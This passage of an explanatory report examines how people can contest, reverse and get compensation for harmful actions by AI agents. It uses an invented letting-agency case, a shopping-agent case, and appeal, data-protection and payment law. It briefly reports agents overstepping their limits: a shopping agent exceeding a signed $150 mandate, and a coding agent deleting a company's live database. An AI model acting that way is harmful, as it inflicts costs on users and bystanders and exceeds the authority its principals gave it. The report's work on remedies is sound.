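5. **Review the whole task within a month.** Someone who didn't set up the agent works back from the closure, reads the records and asks the suppliers for theirs.
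6. **Apply one test.** The reviewer asks whether a careful agency with the right facts might well have reached a different result. If the tenant raises a plausible point and the agency has lost the relevant record, the tenant wins that point.
7. **Answer in writing.** The reply gives reasons and lists every correction. If the tenant loses, the agency sends the case to an outside reviewer without waiting for them to ask.
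8. **Look for other people.** The agency searches for applications that used the same debt record or had the same address problem.

The agency would probably object most to losing when a record is missing, since records sometimes go missing innocently. But the tenant can't supply the agency's logs, and without this rule an operator would benefit from keeping fewer records. Dawn reports that Appeals Centre Europe often, but not always, ruled for the user when a platform provided no details. YouTube sent the centre no content between November 2024 and August 2025, and the centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes.

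Of these disputes, those over account suspensions may be the most similar to a dispute over an agent's series of actions, because a suspension can depend on many posts. Appeals Centre Europe says that in the vast majority of suspension disputes, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content it needs to review the decision independently.

The insurance figures also give some support to sending failed appeals to an outsider automatically. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. A US government watchdog has suggested that this could encourage insurers to review refusals closely at the first appeal, which they hear themselves, and may partly explain why appeals succeed more often in Medicare Advantage. Under HealthCare.gov plans, people have to ask for outside review, and they did so for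 only 4% of the refusals that insurers upheld. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a right to outside review. A small letting agency might find it too expensive to send every case, but it could send a random sample, along with any case where someone lost their home.

The ICO could make parts of this procedure standard. Burges Salmon (2026) notes that regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Two short rules in that code would help a lot. One would let people complain about an outcome without identifying the decision behind it, and the other would require organisations to accept complaints from people who never used the agent.

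### Signs that the procedure is failing

Pi and colleagues identified six ways in which organisations resist challenges to their AI systems. Each has a recognisable version at a letting agency.

| Form of resistance | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Replies blame the data supplier's agent and stop there |
| Denying or playing down the harm | Replies describe a lost flat as a scheduling problem |
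| Restricting challenges | The form won't accept a complaint without the date of a decision |
| Justifying the algorithm | Replies explain that the closing rule worked as designed |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Reviewers can't open the vendor's records, or applicants can't see their own |
| Making strategic concessions or delaying | The tenant gets £50 as a goodwill gesture while the debt stays on file, or nearly every case takes three months |

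The number of complaints is also informative. If 7,000 people a month don't get a home and only three of them complain, the most likely explanation is that the others don't know they can.

The share of successful appeals is harder to interpret. The ICO says that if reviewers regularly change decisions, the system may have a problem. A share close to zero is also worrying, because reviewers may only be confirming what the agent did. Among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025, the share ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene, and a high share could mean generous reviewers or careless first decisions. An agency would learn more by recording which step each successful appeal corrected. If the old-address mistake keeps appearing, the agency is correcting it only for people who appeal and has not fixed the underlying fault.

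The agency should also look at who complains. If every complaint in a year comes from an applicant, it probably isn't reaching people like the stranger whose debt ended up in the tenant's file.

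## Reversing the actions and compensating the loss

If the reviewer accepts everything the tenant says, the letting agency can reopen the file that afternoon. But by then the landlord may have signed a contract with somebody else, other landlords may have bought the same false debt record, and whoever lives at 12 Mill Lane may have read the letter.

A refused loan is much easier to put right than the actions of the letting agency's AI agent. The lender only has to overturn its refusal for the borrower to get the money, a few weeks late, and little else has happened because of the refusal. The AI agent acted in small steps over three days, and other people and software have been relying on the results ever since.

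The tenant can therefore hope for correct records and perhaps the £1,500, but probably not the flat. People who buy things through agents have better ways to get a mistake fixed, though these do very little for anyone who hasn't bought anything.

### What can an operator undo?

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always cut text from the agent's working context, but it can undo only some of the agent's changes to the world. This is right for an agent working alone, but the "payment risk" note was in shared memory, and deleting it there doesn't remove it from anything other agents have since written.

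*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into three types. Here they are with examples from lettings:

| Type of action | What puts it right | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The software restores the earlier state | Holding a viewing slot | Nothing, if nobody relied on it in the meantime |
| Offsettable | A new action, called a compensating action, counters the effect | Sending a wrong message, then a correction | The recipient has still read the first message |
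| Irreversible | Nothing, or nothing at a sensible cost | Deleting the only copy of a file | The whole effect |

The type often depends on the circumstances. For example, both papers list a settled payment as irreversible, presumably because software can't take the money back unless the recipient cooperates, but shops often refund customers. Deleting data is harmless if somebody kept a separate copy. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, that tried to fix a login problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live database.

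Whether an action can be reversed also depends on timing. The closure of the tenant's file could be reversed until the landlord signed with someone else. That is the reason for contacting the landlord on the day a complaint arrives and asking them to wait.

*Task-State Governance* also warns against giving users an "illusion of complete reversibility". Before users undo anything, its proposed software shows them which effects it can't reverse. The letting agency should be equally frank with the tenant. Saying "We have corrected your application" would be misleading, because the file is now accurate but the flat is no longer available.

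### Running a chain backwards

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the "saga", a method for undoing long database transactions. A saga splits a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with a compensating transaction. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

An agent that lets a flat successfully might work through this list:

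| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold the flat for an applicant | Release the flat |
| 2 | Take a £300 deposit | Refund £300 |
| 3 | Book a cleaner | Cancel the cleaner |
| 4 | Tell the other applicants that the flat has gone | None that really works |

If no cleaner is available, the software refunds the deposit and then releases the flat. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps rely on earlier ones. Software that released the flat first could rent it to somebody else while still holding the first applicant's money.

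Step 4 comes last because the other applicants will start looking elsewhere once they are told, and an apology won't bring all of them back. If the agent told them first and the deposit then failed, the landlord could end up with no tenant. This order is harder to guarantee with an agent, because it picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, but the operator can still label its tools in advance. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that operators classify actions as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and allow non-compensable actions only with explicit authorisation.

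Researchers have adapted sagas to agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, SagaLLM, which uses a language model to write the compensating actions while planning the task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. But *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM also relies on a model to work out the inputs for those actions, so a made-up input could lead to a refund of the wrong amount. When several agents work at once, undoing one agent's steps may also disrupt what the others have done since.

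None of this would have saved the tenancy. A saga starts undoing its steps when one fails, and the software recorded all 40 as successful. The agent left the least reversible step until last, but nobody used the time before it to check that the request for documents had arrived. So a complaint has to start the reversal, perhaps weeks later, and the operator then needs to know what to undo.

The data source field in the audit trail helps here. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, likewise suggests linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. However, only 27 of the 435 works it classified offered any way to roll anything back.

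### Undoing the five steps

| Step | Can the companies undo it? | What they should do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: attaches the debt | Mostly | Remove the debt from the tenant's file and correct the match at the data supplier | Copies held by anyone else who received it |
| 14: writes "payment risk" | Yes, inside the agency | Delete the note and recheck the steps that used it | Anything the scheduling vendor copied |
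| 23: gives the last viewing slot | No, the viewings are over | Offer an early viewing of another flat | The lost chance |
| 31: writes to the old address | Only offset it | Send the request again, and ask the occupant to return or destroy the letter | The occupant may have read it |
| 40: closes the file | Only while the flat is free | Reopen the file | The lost flat, if the landlord has let it |

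A human should pause the agency's agent and correct the data before letting any software process the application. If the steps were undone in strict reverse order, the agency would reopen the file before anyone had removed the debt, and its agent could make the same judgement again.

The debt record will take the most work, because by now it may be in the supplier's database, the tenant's file, the vendor's system, several backups and other landlords' files. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay. Article 19 then requires the organisation to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the tenant asks, the organisation must also name those recipients. The UK has kept its own versions of both rights.

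In the tenant's case, the correction should travel like this:

1. The tenant tells the data supplier that the debt isn't theirs. While the supplier checks, Article 18 lets the tenant insist that it store the record without otherwise using it, so the next landlord doesn't get a copy.
2. The supplier removes the link between the debt and the tenant.
3. The supplier notifies the letting agency and any other landlord or lender that received the record.
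4. The agency corrects its own file and notifies the scheduling vendor, if the vendor received the record or the note.

Each company notifies only those it gave the data to, so the correction stops wherever somebody failed to record a recipient.

Article 19 covers the data but not every conclusion that somebody drew from it. The supplier would tell the agency about the debt but may not know about the "payment risk" note, so the tenant has to challenge the note separately. The agency might answer that the note accurately records what its agent concluded at the time, but that is a poor answer when the conclusion was based on somebody else's debt. If the agency insists on keeping the note as evidence, it should at least mark the note as wrong and prevent its agents from accessing it.

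The agency should likewise correct step 6 in the action log by adding a new entry and restricting access to the old one, because rewriting the old entry would destroy the proof of the mistake.

The stranger's debt is probably recorded accurately, but in the wrong place. Article 19 requires notices only to the companies that received the data, so the stranger wouldn't learn from them that a letting agency had been reading about their finances. A separate rule on data breaches requires the responsible company to tell the stranger only if the breach puts them at high risk.

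### Recourse, repair, reparation and prevention

Correcting the records stops the harm from spreading, but the tenant is still £1,500 worse off. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, offer a useful way to keep these apart. They study AI supply chains, in which several companies contribute data, models and software to one product. In their terms, recourse stops the harm, repair returns the person to their earlier position, reparation compensates them, and prevention reduces the harm before it happens. ("Recourse" has a different meaning in research on refused loans.)

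Each of the four remedies requires consensus and achievability. Consensus means that the necessary parties agree to the remedy or are effectively compelled to accept it. Achievability means that the remedy is physically, technically and legally possible.

| Remedy | For the tenant | Who has to agree | Is it achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The companies stop using the false debt | The data supplier and the agency | Yes |
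| Repair | The tenant gets the flat | The agency and the landlord | Only while the flat is free |
| Reparation | The tenant gets £1,500 | Whichever company is liable, or a court that orders it to pay | Yes |
| Prevention | The agency confirms addresses and the supplier matches people more carefully | The agency and the supplier | Yes, at some cost |

For the tenant, repair is likely to fail because it isn't achievable, and reparation because there is no consensus on it. The £300 deposit should be the easiest part to recover. In England an agency can keep a holding deposit if the applicant doesn't take reasonable steps towards the tenancy, and this agency presumably kept it because the documents were missing. That reason is hard to defend now that the agency has accepted that it sent the request for them to the wrong address. The agency will resist paying the other £1,200 more strongly, because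 the tenant spent that money on temporary housing and the agency never received it.

Hopkins and colleagues use a hypothetical hospital case to show how market structure affects reversal and compensation. A company updates its software for transcribing doctors' speech, and the new version mistranscribes some medical terms spoken by doctors with certain accents. The errors enter patients' records and make another company's sepsis-prediction model less accurate, so several hospitals stop using that model.

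If one company owned the whole chain, it could fix the fault fairly easily but would have little incentive to admit it or compensate anyone. In a market of many small companies, a hospital could switch to a different sepsis model, but the new one might depend on the same faulty transcripts. The tenancy case is closer to the second situation. If the letting agency changes its data supplier and the new supplier buys from the same source, the stranger's debt could reappear.

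### When a shopping agent buys the wrong thing

Purchases have a better system for disputes than lettings because banks and card networks built one long before agents existed. A cardholder can dispute a payment with the bank that issued the card, and the bank can ask for the money back through the card network, which is called a chargeback. The shop can accept the chargeback or send evidence against it, and the network can rule if the two sides still disagree. *Agent Payment Dispute Resolution*, by the software company ATXP, says the usual window for a dispute is about 120 days and the bank provisionally credits the customer's account in the meantime.

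In another invented case, a buyer in Ohio tells a shopping agent to get one coffee machine for no more than $150, including delivery. The agent chooses a machine at $140 and adds a $35 descaling kit, for a total of $175. The shop delivers both, exactly as described.

The buyer's complaint is "I authorised the agent, but not this purchase", and US payment law offers little support for it. The usual grounds for a dispute don't apply, because the goods arrived and work, and nobody stole the card.

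Regulation E sets the federal rules for debit cards and bank accounts. If a thief uses someone's card, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft is usually liable for no more than $50. The bank has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. But a transfer counts as "unauthorized" only if somebody else started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. Transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login generally don't count. Under the official commentary, if a family member or colleague has permission to use the account and exceeds it, the customer is fully liable unless the customer had already told the bank that the person was no longer authorized.

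An AI agent isn't legally a person, so a bank could instead treat the purchase as the buyer's own, which doesn't help the buyer either. The credit card rules also limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use with apparent authority counts as authorised, and an agent with the right card details probably has that authority.

There is a decent reason for this strictness, since the bank can't know what a customer told their brother, and a customer who regretted a purchase could always say that the brother went too far. With agents, though, the instructions can be in writing, and everyone could check them before the money moves.

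### Signed mandates and the $150 limit

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to supply that evidence. A Checkout Mandate is a signed record of what the buyer agreed to buy, and a linked Payment Mandate covers how they pay. When the buyer is present, the payments company Eco describes roughly this sequence:

1. The shop creates a checkout listing the items and the price, and the buyer signs the two mandates.
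2. The company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and gives the agent a credential for paying.
3. The shop checks that the signed checkout matches the one it created, then takes the payment.
4. Receipts record the checkout and the payment, and either side can use them in a dispute.

If the buyer is away, they sign limits in advance, such as which shops the agent may use and what it may buy. PayPal describes an earlier version of the protocol that used different names, including "Cart Mandate" for a purchase with the buyer present. According to AP2's website, groups within FIDO, an industry body for login standards, will continue to standardise the protocol.

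Suppose the buyer in Ohio signed a mandate for one coffee machine at up to $150 in total. Here are three things that could go wrong:

| What the agent buys | Total | Does it break the mandate? | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $140 machine and a $35 kit | $175 | Yes, both the limit and the list of items | Dispute the payment with good evidence |
| A $140 machine that takes the wrong capsules | $140 | No, unless the mandate specified the capsules | Use the shop's returns policy |
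| Two $140 machines, because the first receipt was slow and the agent tried again | $280 | Yes, but it wouldn't if $150 were the limit for each purchase | Dispute the second payment |

In the first case, somebody should have refused the payment, and the signed records would help show whose check failed, but they don't determine how much to refund. The buyer could ask for the $25 above the limit, the $35 for the kit or the whole $175. Returning the kit for a $35 refund seems fairest, since it leaves a $140 purchase that the buyer authorised.

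The last case is the kind of repeated action that *Always-On Agents* warns can happen when software restarts and repeats a step instead of compensating for it. A person who writes "up to $150" would probably not think to specify whether the limit applies to each purchase or to the total.

A mandate can therefore work against the buyer. Signing one for "household goods, up to $500 a month" gives the shop strong evidence that the buyer authorised almost any purchase within those terms. UK law has the same difficulty. Payment companies there generally bear the cost of unauthorised payments, but the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a person who gives an agent £100 a month hasn't specifically authorised any one purchase. It suggests that regulators might divide authorisation into stages, beginning with the user's permission to act within set limits.

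*ADRP* (2026), an individual draft posted with the IETF, the internet's standards body, would add a dispute process to AP2, though it is not a standard. An agent could flag a problem, but the flag would lapse unless the person it works for confirmed it. That person could then pay a fee to make a binding complaint, and an arbitrator could release, refund or split the money. Splitting it would suit the coffee machine case well, as long as the fee was well below $35.

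### Errors made in dealing with someone else's software

American contract law has an older remedy for mistakes in automated transactions. It is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. For example, a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website can undo the order if the shop's software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

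The rule was written for people who deal with a company's software themselves. It would fit well if the buyer had accidentally ordered the descaling kit on a page with no confirmation step. But here the buyer's own agent added the kit, and the Act covers an error that "the individual" makes when dealing with somebody else's software. A court could treat the agent's mistake as the buyer's, though that would stretch the wording. The Act also says that two computer programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms.

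A less familiar rule in the same section may be more useful. If both sides agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, that side can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it. Checking a signed mandate is arguably such a procedure. If the shop had agreed to check the mandate but took $175 without looking at the $150 limit, the buyer would have a good argument for undoing the order.

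### The UK guidance for businesses

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the UK. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even when another company supplied the agent. Businesses that break the law risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the people affected.

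One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds and sometimes ignores the shop's extended returns policy. The CMA tells the business to have an experienced person review conversations regularly and to fix the agent's instructions quickly. In Hopkins and colleagues' terms, this is mostly prevention. The advice in this example doesn't include finding the customers whose refunds the agent has already refused, which would be the obvious repair and an easy one if the business kept decent logs.

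The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) gives an example closer to the coffee machine case, a hypothetical service that shops and switches suppliers for its customers. It suggests mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent "acts outside customer instructions". These are illustrative safeguards rather than legal rules. They would help the buyer who got an unwanted kit more than the one who got the wrong capsules, because the agent that bought the capsules followed its instructions.

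Payment law may still change. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the government consulted in July 2026 on whether the rules on consent and unauthorised payments need to change for agents. On 30 October, the CMA and three other regulators outlined in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) how existing law applies to personal agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that in November the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

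UK shoppers who use an agent could also lose some of the protection they already have. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company liable alongside the seller for many purchases over £100. The consumer group Which? warns that if a third-party shopping agent stands between the buyer and the seller, the card company may claim that Section 75 no longer applies.

### What about people who never bought anything?

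If the tenant paid the £300 deposit by card, they could ask their bank to dispute it, though the agency would cite the missing documents. They would have no grounds to dispute the £1,200 they paid a hotel for temporary housing, because the hotel did nothing wrong. A card dispute could therefore recover at most a fifth of the loss. Consumer law may help slightly more, because the tenant was probably the agency's customer and the CMA can pursue compensation for customers.

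If someone else's booking agent cancels a passenger's seat, the passenger could complain to the airline about their own ticket, but they have no payment to dispute with the agent's operator. They signed no mandate and had no contract with the agent's user. AP2 would produce receipts for the person who got the seat. Under the IETF proposal, only the person the agent works for can make a binding complaint, so the passenger couldn't make one. The stranger in the tenant's file has no transaction to dispute.

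Other operators could adopt the provisional credit from Regulation E, which requires a bank that needs more than ten business days to investigate to put the money back in the meantime. If a letting agency had to cover temporary housing on similar terms, the tenant wouldn't need a spare £1,200 to get through a three-month review, and the agency would have a good reason to finish sooner. The agency would sometimes pay tenants whose claims turned out to be wrong, and it would struggle to recover the money because, unlike a bank, it can't take it back out of the customer's account.
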